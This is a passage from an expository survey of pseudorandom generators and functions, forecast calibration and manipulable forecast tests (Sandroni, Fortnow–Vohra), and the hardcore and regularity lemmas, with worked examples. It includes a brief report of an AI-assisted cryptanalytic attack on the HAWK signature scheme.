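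The construction starts with a generator G that doubles the length of its seed. G₀(s) and G₁(s) are the left and right halves of its output on the seed s. The key is at the top of a tree, and each string s above the bottom row has G₀(s) below it on the left and G₁(s) below it on the right. The function's value at an input is the string reached by following the input's bits down from the key, going left on 0 and right on 1. For example, the value at input 110 is G₀(G₁(G₁(key))). For 100-bit inputs the bottom row has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, but computing any one of them takes only 100 runs of G.

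The proof is another hybrid argument, with one step for each level of the tree. Hybrid i puts truly random strings at level i and computes everything below them with G. Hybrid 0 is the pseudorandom function and hybrid 100 is a truly random one. If a tester distinguishes these two with an advantage of 0.1, it distinguishes some pair of adjacent hybrids with an advantage of at least 0.001, and can be used to distinguish a batch of G's outputs from coin tosses. This takes polynomial time because each random string is generated only when it is needed to answer one of the tester's questions.

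Goldreich and colleagues also describe the result as an exam. A learner asks for the function's values at many inputs and then names a new input. The examiner presents the function's value there and a random string, in random order. No polynomial-time learner can tell which is which with probability noticeably above 1/2. They compare this to physics, where one might hope to infer simple laws approximately from well-chosen experiments. If one-way functions exist, a rule's simplicity doesn't guarantee that it can be inferred this way, because some rules are quick to compute with a key but impossible to infer in polynomial time without it.

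### One-way functions

A function f is one-way if a polynomial-time program can compute it, but every polynomial-time program given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input that f maps to the same value. Multiplying two large random primes is a well-known candidate. *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function* (Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 1999) completed the proof that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

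A pseudorandom generator is itself a one-way function, because a fast way to invert it would also distinguish its outputs from coin tosses. Suppose G stretches 100 bits to 200, and a fast program often finds a seed for G's outputs. A distinguisher can run that program on any 200-bit string and check whether G maps the returned seed to the string. The check often succeeds on G's outputs but almost never on coin tosses, since at most one string in 2¹⁰⁰ has a seed.

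The converse is simplest when f rearranges the strings of a given length, so that no two inputs share an output. Blum and Micali's scheme computes x, f(x), f(f(x)) and so on. From each term it takes one bit that is easy to compute from that term but hard to guess from the next one, and outputs these bits in reverse order. Anyone who knows f(x) can compute all the bits that precede x's bit in the output. A method for predicting x's bit from those earlier bits would therefore also guess it from f(x), which is hard by assumption. In 1989 Goldreich and Levin showed that the parity of a random subset of x's bits can serve as the hard bit.

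Applying f repeatedly can destroy randomness if several inputs share an output. Håstad and colleagues run many independent copies of f in parallel and even out the results with hash functions. According to Holenstein's *Pseudorandom Generators from One-Way Functions*, this construction needs a seed of order n⁸ bits for a function with n-bit inputs, or 10¹⁶ bits for n = 100 before constant factors. Haitner, Reingold and Vadhan (2013) gave a simpler and more efficient construction in *Efficiency Improvements in Constructing Pseudorandom Generators from One-Way Functions*.

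### Generators slower than their tests

A cryptographic generator runs faster than many of the tests it must pass. It might take n² steps, while an attacker may take n³ or n¹⁰. This suits cryptography because honest users run the generator all the time, and an attacker may be willing to use far more computing time. Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, calls such generators "general-purpose" because one generator serves every efficient application, including those that run longer than the generator.

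By contrast, in *derandomization*, which converts randomized algorithms into deterministic ones, the generator can be much slower than the algorithm it has to fool. Suppose an algorithm gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3 when it runs on coin tosses. The deterministic version runs it on the generator's output for every possible seed and takes the majority answer. If replacing the coin tosses with the generator's output lowers the success probability by less than 0.1, more than 56% of the seeds give the right answer, so the majority answer is right. With 20-bit seeds this takes about a million runs. Trying all seeds of length ℓ takes at least 2^ℓ steps, so the generator may take about 2^ℓ steps too.

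Nisan and Wigderson use this freedom in *Hardness vs. Randomness*. They take a function f whose value small circuits can't guess noticeably better than a coin flip, and apply it to many overlapping subsets of the seed's bits. A toy example has 49 seed bits in a 7 × 7 grid. Each polynomial of degree at most 2, with arithmetic modulo 7, picks one position in every column. There are 7³ = 343 such polynomials, and any two share at most two positions. Applying f to the seven bits that each polynomial picks gives 343 output bits.

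If a small circuit predicts one of these output bits from the earlier ones, we can fix the 42 seed bits that don't affect the predicted bit, using values that preserve the circuit's success. Each earlier output bit then depends on at most two of the remaining seven seed bits, so a table with four entries can replace it. Together, the circuit and the tables predict f from its seven input bits, which contradicts the assumption that f is hard. A function of seven bits is never hard, but the same argument works on larger grids.

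Nisan and Wigderson's generator needs only a hard function that is computable in exponential time, which is a weaker assumption than the existence of a one-way function. If the function is hard enough, every efficient randomized algorithm for a yes/no problem has an efficient deterministic counterpart. The generator needs no unproved assumption for constant-depth circuits, in which every path from input to output passes through a bounded number of gates.

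In both settings, someone who holds the seed can compute every bit in advance, while the testers can hardly do better than assign each bit a probability of 1/2. In derandomization, the seed's holder may also need more time than the testers have. In cryptography, a phone with the seed can predict every bit of a sequence that a supercomputer without it can hardly distinguish from coin tosses. So a predictor with less computing power than its testers may still predict far better than they do if it holds a few hundred bits that they lack.

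### What the security of a generator rests on

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which is still an open question. If P = NP, a polynomial-time program could solve every problem whose solutions a polynomial-time program can check. Checking that a seed produces a given string is easy, so finding the seed would be easy too, and every cryptographic generator would fail.

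Even a proof of P ≠ NP might not be enough, because nobody knows whether it would imply that one-way functions exist, as Håstad and colleagues point out. P ≠ NP means only that, for some problem with checkable solutions, every fast algorithm fails on some instances. Cryptography needs a fast way to generate random instances with their solutions, where fast algorithms fail on nearly all the instances. Goldreich and colleagues report that Levin described a specific generator that is secure if any generator is, but this doesn't establish that a secure generator exists.

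Trust in a particular scheme therefore depends on the failure of past attempts to break it. Yao's theorem covers efficient tests that nobody has thought of yet, but only if the generator passes every efficient next-bit test. The evidence that it does comes from the attacks people have tried, which are a much smaller set.

The recent history of HAWK shows how different these two sets can be. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, not a pseudorandom generator. The holder of a secret key signs messages, anyone can check the signatures with a public key, and nobody without the secret key should be able to forge one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that HAWK, a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who was not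 an expert in this branch of cryptography, then found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain symmetry in HAWK's lattice if there was an efficient way to find it. The model found an efficient way, although one of the two AI agents investigating the idea had first rejected it as infeasible. The attack halves the effective key size, so keys would have to be twice as long to give the same security. For the small version HAWK-256, the expected amount of computation needed to recover the secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

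The attack still takes exponential time, and larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to break, so it doesn't show that HAWK fails against polynomial-time attackers under the definitions above. It refutes a more specific claim about how much work an attacker needs, which users of a fixed key size rely on. That claim was already false during both rounds of review. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published it.

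## Testing probability forecasters, from 1982

The seed determines a generator's output, but a weather forecaster sees each day's weather before giving the next forecast and may know how a tester will judge the record. Each day, the input x is the record so far, and the true probability is the chance of rain given that record.

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed judging such a forecaster by long-run calibration. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, measure miscalibration with a *calibration score*, which is the squared gap between each forecast value and the share of rain on the days that received it, averaged over all days. Suppose dry and wet days alternate. Forecasting 70% every day gives a score of (0.5 − 0.7)² = 0.04, and forecasting 50% every day gives 0. Forecasting 10% on dry days and 90% on wet days gives 0.01, slightly worse than the constant 50%, though far more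 informative.

Dawid proved that a forecaster who reports the true probabilities ends up calibrated with probability 1. He also found a way to defeat any deterministic forecasting method, which Vovk, Takemura and Shafer discuss in *Defensive Forecasting*. If it rains exactly when the day's forecast is below 1/2, each forecast value differs by at least 1/2 from the share of rainy days among the days with that forecast, and the calibration score never falls below 1/4. Anyone who knows the method can compute its forecasts in advance, so every deterministic method fails on some fixed sequence of wet and dry days.

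### Forecasters who toss coins

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated on every sequence, with probability as close to 1 as desired, while knowing nothing about the weather. This holds even if an adversary who knows the method and all the past forecasts chooses the weather, provided the adversary chooses each day's weather before the forecaster makes that day's random draw.

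*Expressible inspections* (Hu and Shmaya, 2013) gives a simple test that shows why this helps. A forecast is high if it is at least 1/2, and low otherwise. The forecaster gets a penalty point for a dry day after a high forecast or a wet day after a low one, and a credit otherwise. The forecaster fails if, after many days, penalties exceed credits by more than a set fraction of the days. Under Dawid's rule, a deterministic forecaster gets a penalty every day.

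The randomizing forecaster tracks the net penalty from its high forecasts and the net penalty from its low ones, and favours the kind of forecast with the smaller penalty. Suppose the penalty is 3 points for high forecasts and 1 for low ones. The forecaster then gives a low forecast (25%) with probability 3/4 and a high one (75%) with probability 1/4. The squares of the penalties add up to 9 + 1 = 10. If it rains, a low forecast changes this sum to 9 + 4 = 13 and a high one changes it to 4 + 1 = 5, for an expected value of 11. If it stays dry, the two sums are 9 and 17, and the expected value is again 11. Whatever the weather, the expected sum of squares grows by at most 1 a day. After 10,000 days, the expected total of the two penalties is therefore at most about 141 points, or 1.4% of the number of days.

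Foster and Vohra's survey proves the general result with the *minimax theorem*. In a finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss, if a player can guarantee some expected payoff after learning how the opponent will randomize, the player can also guarantee it without learning this, by randomizing suitably. If the forecaster knew how Nature would randomize, they could use that and the record so far to calculate each day's chance of rain, round it to the nearest 1/k, and expect a calibration score of at most 1/k over a long enough period. By the theorem, some randomized method achieves the same expected score against every sequence.

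This proof does not give a practical way to forecast, because even with forecasts in tenths and only ten days, there are 11¹⁰²³ deterministic methods to randomize over. But Hu and Shmaya report that researchers have found polynomial-time methods for every calibration test in the literature.

Such a forecaster can also pass stricter calibration tests. A *checking rule* selects days, as von Mises's selection rules select terms, and the forecasts must also be calibrated on the selected days. (Multicalibration later required something similar for groups of inputs.) Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that for any countable collection of checking rules, including all the rules that a computer program can carry out, some randomized method satisfies every rule on every sequence. Its forecasts show no lasting mismatch with the weather on the days selected by any of the rules, but they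 may never come close to the true probabilities.

### Sandroni's theorem

The problem extends beyond calibration. A pass/fail forecast test that decides after n days *passes the truth* with probability 1 − ε if a forecaster who reports the true probabilities passes at least that often, whatever those probabilities are. A forecaster *ignorantly passes* the test with probability 1 − ε if, for every possible sequence of outcomes, the forecaster passes with at least that probability over their own randomization. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that for every test that passes the truth with probability 1 − ε, some forecaster ignorantly passes it with the same probability.

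The proof again sets up a game, which the forecaster wins by passing the test. Suppose Nature announces a lottery over possible laws of the weather. The lottery is also a law, since it assigns a probability to every sequence. The forecaster can use it as the forecast and pass with probability at least 1 − ε, because the test passes the true law with at least that probability. Ky Fan's version of the minimax theorem for infinite games then provides one randomized method that does as well without the announcement. Keeping the test secret doesn't help the tester if the forecaster knows how it will be chosen, because a random mixture of tests that pass the true law also passes the true law.

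*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives an example that needs no minimax theorem. The tester passes a forecaster whose forecasts gave the observed sequence a higher probability than a benchmark did. Suppose the benchmark is a fair coin and the period is three days, so each of the eight possible sequences has a benchmark probability of 1/8. The uninformed forecaster picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible and gives each of the others 1/7, and so passes unless the excluded sequence occurs. The chance of passing is 7/8 over three days and about 99.9999% over twenty.

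Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) note in *A Nonmanipulable Test* that a forecaster who only wants to be calibrated should welcome these results. But a tester who wants to find out whether the forecaster knows something learns almost nothing from the test, because she can predict the verdict before any data arrive.

### Tests that escape the theorem

Sandroni's theorem assumes that the test decides by a fixed date and uses only the forecasts actually issued. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg dropped both assumptions in 2006. Their test evaluates a complete theory, which gives the chance of rain after every possible history, and may need the entire infinite sequence to decide. They proved that an uninformed forecaster can't be sure of passing it, but the proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute.

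Olszewski and Sandroni's 2009 test doesn't need that hypothesis. The tester first makes a numbered list of sequences, for example all those with finitely many wet days. She surrounds the i-th sequence with a neighbourhood of all the sequences that agree with it for a certain number of days. For a given k, she chooses enough days that the neighbourhood, excluding the listed sequence itself, has probability at most 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ⁱ⁾ under the forecaster's theory. Excluding the listed sequences, all the neighbourhoods together then have probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. A theory fails if the observed sequence is not on the list but lies in one of the neighbourhoods for every k. A true theory therefore fails with probability zero. Any randomized choice of theories is certain to fail on a topologically large set of sequences.

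A topologically large set can still have very low probability. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that, for any finite list of possible laws, an uninformed forecaster can make failure unlikely on a set of sequences that has probability close to 1 under every law on the list. The result therefore shows that an uninformed forecaster can't be guaranteed to pass, but it gives little information about how often one would fail in practice.

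A tester needs access to a forecaster's complete theory to screen out uninformed forecasters. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, consider tests that can reject at any time but use only the outcomes and forecasts up to that point. If such a test passes forecasters who know the true probabilities, an uninformed forecaster can pass it too, however long the record. Shmaya extended this result to tests that may wait forever before rejecting. With the complete theory, a tester can count a prediction such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will also rain the day after" against the theory even if tomorrow is dry. The tester loses this kind of evidence when forecasters report only the next day's probability.

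Pomatto instead restricts Nature by assuming that the true law belongs to a known set, and requires forecasters to announce a law from that set. Roughly, testing works if some weighted average of the laws in the set is very different from each of them. For example, suppose it rains independently each day with a fixed but unknown probability. The forecaster must name one probability and fails if the data indicate a different one. But in a case this simple, according to the 2008 paper, the tester could estimate the probability from the data without an expert.

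### Defensive forecasting

Vovk and colleagues found a deterministic way to pass a large class of tests. They express a test as a bettor who gambles at the forecaster's odds, as in Ville's theory of martingales. Before each forecast, the bettor announces a stake S(p) for every forecast p that might come, where a positive stake is a bet on rain and a negative one is a bet against it. After the outcome y, the bettor gains

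S(p) × (y − p).

If S is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the stake jump, the forecaster can always prevent a gain. There are only three cases:

- If S(p) = 0 for some p, the forecaster announces that p, and the bettor stakes nothing.
- If S is always positive, the forecaster announces 1. The bettor then gains nothing if it rains and loses S(1) if it doesn't.
- If S is always negative, the forecaster announces 0, and again the bettor can't gain.

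A continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero, so there are no other cases. For example, a bettor who thinks rain has a 60% chance might stake 0.6 − p when the forecast is p. The forecaster then announces 60%, which makes the stake zero, so the bettor's capital doesn't grow whether or not it rains.

Dawid's rule is consistent with this. Under that rule, a bettor who stakes +1 when the forecast is below 1/2 and −1 otherwise wins at least 1/2 every day, but the stake jumps at 1/2. If the stake has to change smoothly from +1 to −1, it is zero somewhere in between. Vovk and colleagues show that against Dawid's rule their calibrated forecaster's predictions approach 1/2, some slightly below it and some slightly above. Someone who reads the forecasts to a limited number of decimal places can't detect the miscalibration.

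A tutorial by Perdomo and Recht, *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025), shows that such a forecaster needs very little information. If the test compares the average forecast with the share of wet days, the method forecasts 0 on the first day and then forecasts 1 after a wet day and 0 after a dry one. Over T days, the forecasts add up to the number of wet days in the first T − 1 days, so the average forecast and the share of wet days differ by at most 1/T. More generally, the tester can weight each day's error y − p by each of several features of the input and the forecast. If the features are bounded and vary continuously with the forecast, the method keeps every weighted average error below a constant divided by √T. The forecasts then satisfy a sequential form of outcome indistinguishability.

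The forecaster finds each forecast with a short binary search, which takes only slightly more computing time than evaluating the features. So an uninformed forecaster can pass such tests with little more computing time than the tester needs.

### Tests that limit the forecaster's computing time

Sandroni's theorem allows the uninformed forecaster unlimited computation. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (2006, published in *Econometrica* in 2009), Fortnow and Vohra asked what happens when that computation is limited. Their tests give a result by a fixed date and use only the forecasts actually issued.

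The first result concerns a tester with slightly more time than the forecaster. For a deterministic forecaster with running time t(n), the tester builds a sequence s* by running the forecaster each day and choosing the outcome to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. If the observed sequence differs from s*, the test passes every forecaster. If it equals s*, the test multiplies the probabilities that a forecaster gave to the observed outcomes and passes that forecaster only if the product is at least ε.

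A forecaster who reports the true probabilities can fail only if s* occurs and its true probability is below ε, so the chance of failure is below ε. The original forecaster gives s* a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, so if Nature produces s*, that forecaster fails once 2⁻ⁿ is below ε. With ε = 0.01, seven days are enough. The test's running time is t(n) multiplied by a polynomial. Fortnow and Vohra extend the construction to a single sequence on which every forecaster with running time t(n) eventually fails.

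#### The factoring test

The second result reverses the roles, and a test that runs in linear time defeats forecasters with much more computing time. It treats the record of wet and dry days as a string of bits. The first part of the string encodes a number m, and the rest is a possible list of m's prime factors in decreasing order. The test has three steps:

1. Check whether the listed numbers are prime and multiply to m. If not, pass the forecaster.
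2. If they are, multiply the probabilities that the forecaster gave to the bits of the list, each given the bits before it.
3. Pass the forecaster if this product is at least ε, and otherwise fail it.

For example, m = 91 (1011011 in binary) has the factors 13 and 7, which are 1101 and 0111 in four bits each. With ε = 0.01, a forecaster who gives 50% every day assigns this eight-bit list a probability of 1/256 ≈ 0.004 and fails. A forecaster who gives each correct bit 90% assigns the list a probability of 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 and passes.

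A forecaster who gives the true probabilities still passes, except with probability below ε. For example, if the weather is a series of fair coin tosses, the correct forecast is 50% every day, and the bits of 91 are followed by the correct factors only once in 256 times. In general, a truthful forecaster fails only when the correct list appears even though its true probability given m was below ε. The chance of this is below ε for each m, so it is below ε overall.

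An ignorant passer has to pass on every sequence, including, for every m, the one that spells out m and then its factors. A program can therefore use the forecaster to factor m. It gives the forecaster the bits of m as the weather so far and gets back the probability that the next bit is 1. It then picks the next bit at random with that probability, feeds it back as the next day's weather, and repeats until the list of factors is complete. Since the forecaster passes on the correct sequence, the program produces the correct factors with probability at least ε. It can check the factors by multiplying them, and try again if they are wrong. If ε = 0.01, the chance that 500 attempts all fail is less than 1%.

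Checking a list of factors takes polynomial time. Adding irrelevant bits to the end of the sequence makes it long enough that the test runs in time linear in its length. A polynomial-time forecaster that ignorantly passed would provide a fast factoring method, and nobody has yet published one. The result doesn't depend on a few unusually hard numbers. If Nature picks two large random primes, announces their product and then the primes, a forecaster who passes can factor such products on average, which would break many cryptosystems in current use.

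Predictor A in the hidden-rule example, which always gives 1/2, passed because no permitted test could compute the rule. The factoring test can't compute the factors either, but its outcomes are many bits of a single answer, so it can check them together once they are all recorded. If it saw only one bit of one factor for each number, it would have nothing to check. So a weak test can require a very powerful predictor when the answer is hard to find but easy to verify.

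The demand covers only the problem that the test's designer chose. A weather record would almost never contain a large number followed by its prime factors, so nearly any forecaster would pass the factoring test on real weather. Passing on a sequence that does contain factors doesn't show whether the forecaster can factor or somebody supplied the answer. Foster and Vohra's survey cautions that when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test, one should doubt the forecast's reliability.

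#### The PSPACE test

Fortnow and Vohra's third result raises the demand much further. PSPACE is the class of yes/no problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, the class of problems whose yes answers have proofs that are quick to check. Nobody knows of short written proofs for the hardest problems in PSPACE, but Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, showed that they have *interactive proofs*, in which a powerful prover answers a series of random questions from a polynomial-time verifier. The right answers always convince the verifier of a true statement, and no prover has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

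In this test, the record encodes a statement followed by the questions and answers of such a conversation. The forecaster fails only if three conditions all hold: the conversation would convince the verifier; the forecaster treated each question as unpredictable, giving it a probability of at most 1/√q, where q is the number of possible questions; and the forecaster gave the prover's answers a combined probability of at most 1/n.

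Except for a few unlucky questions, only one series of answers can convince the verifier. If the true probability of that series is at most 1/n, it rarely occurs, so a truthful forecaster rarely fails. The second condition ensures that unlucky questions are rare too. An ignorant forecaster that passes the test must give the convincing answers a combined probability above 1/n in most conversations. Answers drawn at random from its forecasts therefore convince the verifier about once in n attempts when the statement is true and almost never when it is false, so a polynomial number of repetitions decides the problem. This test also runs in linear time.

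### Which forecasters can still pass in ignorance

These results depend on Nature being able to produce the hard sequences. Chung, Lui and Pass (2013), in *Can theories be tested?*, prove that if a polynomial-time algorithm implements Nature, an uninformed polynomial-time forecaster can pass every polynomial-time test that passes the truth. This is consistent with the example of two random primes if Nature's algorithm has to compute each day's chance of rain from the public record alone. Picking primes and multiplying them is fast, but only the product is public, so a Nature without private memory of the primes would have to factor it.

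Hu and Shmaya construct a test that passes the truth but that no computer program can ignorantly pass, however long it runs. As in the 2008 work by Olszewski and Sandroni, the test uses only issued forecasts and may reject at any time. It can also run in linear time, and the proof doesn't depend on factoring being hard. An ignorant method could pass any computable test if it had access to answers to the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program ever stops. No program can answer that question in general, so no real forecaster has such access.

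### Experts who can find out more

In all these results, an expert is someone who already knows the true probabilities. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, instead define expertise as the ability to acquire information. They replace the test with a contract and ask who would accept it.

Suppose the weather follows one of two models, one giving rain a 75% chance and the other 25%. An expert can run a study that identifies the right model three times out of four. Under the contract, a forecaster receives $45, names the less likely outcome, and pays a $100 penalty if that outcome occurs. A charlatan who considers the models equally likely expects to pay 0.5 × $100 = $50, which is more than $45, and turns the contract down. An expert with the same beliefs can run the study and name the outcome it makes less likely, which then occurs with probability 3/8. If the study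 costs $5, the expert's expected profit is 45 − 37.50 − 5 = $2.50. The expert therefore accepts the contract, although both would give the same forecast before the study.

An expert with any other belief about the two models can also accept without expecting a loss, but so can a charlatan who is 90% sure of one model and puts the risk of the penalty at 30%. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert deters charlatans of every belief, and that if forecasters cannot learn, such a contract deters no charlatans at all. Their positive result also requires a risk-neutral forecaster and a tester who knows limits on what the information costs and how much it helps. The result allows the charlatan to learn a little, as long as the expert can reduce the risk of the penalty by sufficiently more.

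## The hardcore lemma and the regularity lemma, 1995 to 2009

In the hidden-rule example, no permitted test can predict anything about the outcomes. Most real outcomes are partly predictable, meaning a simple procedure gets many cases right and some wrong. In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo proved that a partly predictable rule behaves like a hidden rule on one fixed part of its inputs. In 2009 Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan derived this from a more general result about predictors.

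### The hardcore lemma

Let g be a rule that gives each input the outcome 0 or 1, and suppose that every function in some class gets at least 10% of the inputs wrong. Impagliazzo's *hardcore lemma*, in its modern form, shows that there is then a *hardcore set*, containing 20% of the inputs, on which no function in the class predicts g noticeably better than a coin flip. The same set works for every function in the class, even though different functions may err on different inputs. In general, if every function has an error rate of at least δ, there is a hardcore set containing a fraction 2δ of the inputs.

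For example, suppose three judges vote yes or no, all eight combinations are equally likely, and g is the majority verdict. The functions in the class may use the votes of judges A and B but not C's. If A and B agree, the verdict is their shared vote. If they disagree, C's vote decides the verdict, and any function of the first two votes is right exactly half the time. The inputs on which A and B disagree form a hardcore set containing 50% of all inputs, and the best function in the class errs on half of these, or 25% of all inputs.

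The lemma assumes that g is hard for a larger class, which includes combinations of many functions from the original class, but its conclusion is only about the original class. Hardness for the original class alone would not be enough. Suppose there are ten inputs and ten functions, each wrong on a different input. Every function errs on 10% of the inputs, but no two inputs form a hardcore set, because eight of the ten functions are right on both. The lemma's assumption excludes this case, because a majority vote of any three of the functions is always right.

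Impagliazzo's proof gave a hardcore set containing a share δ of the inputs, and Holenstein (2004), in *Key Agreement from Weak Bit Agreement*, doubled that share to 2δ. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024) explain in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* why no proof can do better in general. Every function in the class errs on about half of a hardcore set, so if some function errs on only 10% of all inputs, the set can't contain much more than 20% of them.

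Holenstein's proof uses the minimax theorem, as Sandroni's did. Suppose there is no hardcore set, so for every set of 20% of the inputs, some function is right on noticeably more than half of it. By the theorem, a single weighted vote of the functions favours the right answer, on average, over every such set. Take the 20% of inputs where the vote does worst, and let φ be the largest margin for the right answer among them, so that the margin is at least φ on the other 80%. Holenstein's combined predictor follows the vote whenever the margin is φ or more, and otherwise picks its answer at random, with odds that depend linearly on the margin. It is right on all of the 80% and on more than half of the 20%, so it is wrong on fewer than 10% of the inputs. This contradicts the assumption that g is hard for combinations of functions.

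The vote may need many functions. Holenstein's bound is 320,000 for 100-bit inputs and a limit of 55% accuracy on the hardcore set. So to conclude that circuits of 1,000 gates can't exceed 55% there, one must first know that circuits of about 320 million gates err on 10% of all inputs. Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues proved in *The sample complexity of smooth boosting* (2024) that much of this increase in circuit size is unavoidable. Their argument uses the majority verdict of a bigger panel of judges. A function that reads only half of the votes matches the verdict less than 80% of the time. But on every set containing a fixed share of the inputs, some function that reads a single vote matches it noticeably more than half the time. With 101 judges, a single vote matches the verdict on about 54% of all inputs.

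Impagliazzo introduced the lemma to reprove Andrew Yao's result on making hard problems harder. Suppose a simple predictor sees 20 random inputs and must say whether an odd number of them have outcome 1. If even one input lies in the hardcore set, its outcome looks like a coin flip to the predictor, and so does the answer. If the hardcore set contains 20% of all inputs, all 20 inputs miss it with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. The predictor can therefore be right only about 50.6% of the time, although it may be right on 90% of single inputs.

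### Recognizing the hard inputs

In the judges example, anyone who sees the votes of A and B knows whether an input belongs to the hardcore set. Hardcore sets can't always be recognized so easily. Suppose g gives outcome 1 to a randomly chosen 10% of the inputs. The best simple strategy is to guess 0 every time, which is wrong on 10% of the inputs. One hardcore set consists of all the inputs with outcome 1 and equally many random inputs with outcome 0. No simple procedure can recognize this set, because in every large set that a simple procedure can recognize, about 10% of the outcomes are 1.

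In *Dense Subsets of Pseudorandom Sets*, Reingold, Trevisan and colleagues show how to find a recognizable set that meets a weaker requirement. On this set, no function in the class noticeably beats the better of the two constant guesses, "always 0" and "always 1". In the example, the set of all inputs already has this property. The construction, outlined in the blog post *Impagliazzo Hard-Core Sets via "Finitary Ergodic-Theory"*, tests whether some function beats the constant guess and, whenever one does, splits the inputs further according to that function's answers. After k splits there can be 2ᵏ blocks, so the required circuit size grows exponentially as the permitted advantage shrinks.

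So a weak predictor's errors can fall in a specific set of hard inputs even though the predictor can't recognize which inputs are in that set.

### The regularity lemma

Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, allow g to take any values from 0 to 1, so g can be the true probability p*. They prove that every g, however complex, has a simple stand-in h that no test in a given class can tell from g. A test here is a function f that gives each input a number from −1 to 1. Its *correlation* with the error g − h is the average

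E[f(x) × (g(x) − h(x))].

The *regularity lemma* states that for every tolerance ε there is an h for which no test's correlation exceeds ε in either direction. The number of tests needed to build h depends only on ε. Researchers studying fair prediction later adopted the same condition and called it multiaccuracy.

The condition also covers distinguishers. If a distinguisher T(x, y) outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no, its advantage against the predictor h is the absolute value of the correlation for the test f(x) = T(x, 1) − T(x, 0).

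A short version of the proof builds h in steps:

1. Start with h(x) = 1/2 for every input.
2. Look for a test f whose correlation with g − h is above ε. If a correlation is below −ε, use −f instead. If there is no such test, stop.
3. Replace h with h + εf, change any value above 1 to 1 and any value below 0 to 0, and return to step 2.

To see that this process stops, consider the squared distance E[(g − h)²]. It is at most 1/4 at the start, because g is never more than 1/2 away from 1/2. Adding εf changes it to

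E[(g − h − εf)²] = E[(g − h)²] − 2ε × E[f × (g − h)] + ε² × E[f²].

The middle term subtracts more than 2ε², because the correlation is above ε. The last term adds at most ε², because f lies between −1 and 1, so the squared distance falls by more than ε². Clipping h to the range from 0 to 1 can't increase the distance, because g is within that range. Since the squared distance can't fall below 0, the process stops within 1/(4ε²) steps, which is 25 for ε = 0.1. Trevisan and colleagues clip a running total instead, which makes the calculation longer but gives a bound of the same order.

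The judges provide a small example. Let the tests be A's vote and B's vote, with +1 for yes and −1 for no, and let ε be 0.2. At the start, each test has a correlation of 0.25 with g − h. The first step uses A's vote and the second uses B's:

| A | B | Verdict g | h at the start | h after step 1 | h after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| yes | no | C's vote | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
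| no | yes | C's vote | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| no | no | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Squared distance | | | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

Both correlations are now 0.05, so the process stops. With ε = 0.1 it takes four steps and reaches the same h.

The stand-in h is nearly right when A and B agree, and gives 1/2 when they disagree. Trevisan and colleagues stress that h need not be close to g. It may make many errors, but the tests cannot distinguish the inputs where it is too high from those where it is too low. In this example, h is too high on split votes where C votes no and too low on those where C votes yes. Under a fully hidden rule, the process stops before its first step, and h is predictor A, which always gives 1/2.

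### Why the stand-in is larger than its tests

If the tests are circuits of up to s gates, h may need about s/(4ε²) gates, plus some for the additions. Trevisan and colleagues show that h can't in general be much smaller than the tests. With outcomes counted as +1 and −1, they find, for every size s, a rule g whose correlation with every circuit of size s is at most 0.1, although a moderately larger circuit computes g exactly. A stand-in of size s would fail the test f = g, because g has a correlation of 1 with itself and at most 0.1 with the stand-in.

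A pseudorandom generator can be faster than the tests it passes. Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023) conclude in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* that prediction has no counterpart to such a generator. The designer of a generator chooses the rule being tested, whereas a predictor has to imitate a rule that is already given. Dwork and Tankala (2025) show in *Supersimulators* that this limitation can be avoided if the size limit may depend on g.

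### From the regularity lemma to the hardcore lemma

Suppose that g takes only the values 0 and 1, and that every function in a larger class, which includes h, differs from g on at least 10% of the inputs. To keep the counting simple, suppose also that h takes only the values 0 and 1 and differs from g on exactly 100 of 1,000 inputs. Then g is 1 and h is 0 on about 50 of these 100 inputs, and g is 0 and h is 1 on the rest. Otherwise the averages of g and h would differ enough for the constant test f = 1 to detect it.

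If any function in the original class outputs 1 on 30 of the first 50 inputs, it must also output 1 on about 30 of the other 50, or it would distinguish g from h. It therefore guesses g correctly on 30 of the first group and about 20 of the second. That is about 50 out of 100, no better than a coin flip, so the inputs on which h errs form a hardcore set. The opposite of h would be right on all 100, but the original class doesn't contain it.

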